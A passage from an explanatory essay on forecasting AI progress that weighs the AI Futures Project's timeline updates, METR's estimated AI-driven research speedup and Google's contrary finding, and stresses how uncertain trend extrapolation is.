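The agreement between these methods offers limited reassurance because most of them take the fast pace since late 2025 as their starting point. If that pace was misread or proves temporary, they will mostly be wrong together. Under Farmer and Lafond's formula, when the forecast horizon (τ) is as long as the record (m), uncertainty about the true rate adds as much variance as future shocks do. This applies to a forecast for late 2027 that relies on a year of faster progress.

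Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Less than three months earlier, their model put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4 percent, even under its most aggressive assumptions. Either the model's error bands were too narrow or METR's estimate is too high. A 1.1-fold speedup, the bottom of METR's range, would be far less surprising.

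The AI Futures Project deserves credit for publishing forecasts that can be proved wrong. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checked the group's best-known scenario and found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, later revised to 75 percent. Yet all the group's timeline updates since then have moved the dates earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved one author's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly and added new methods. Time horizons had proved a poor basis for forecasting, because nobody knows what horizon would correspond to an automated programmer, or whether any finite horizon would.

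By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. AI was automating parts of the work, but people remained involved. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed its newest model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment.

Both findings can be true. Each company uses its own index, and automation may have reached one company sooner, much as deep learning reached speech recognition before chess. Extrapolating from Google's record gives a later date than extrapolating from Anthropic's, and no record goes back far enough to settle which to use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that the field has too few resolved forecasts to tell whose probabilities deserve trust. It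 recommends frequent monitoring, both to extend the trend and to detect a break in it. A forecaster who monitored ImageNet this way would still have forecast 2012 badly, but would have had a good forecast by 2014.
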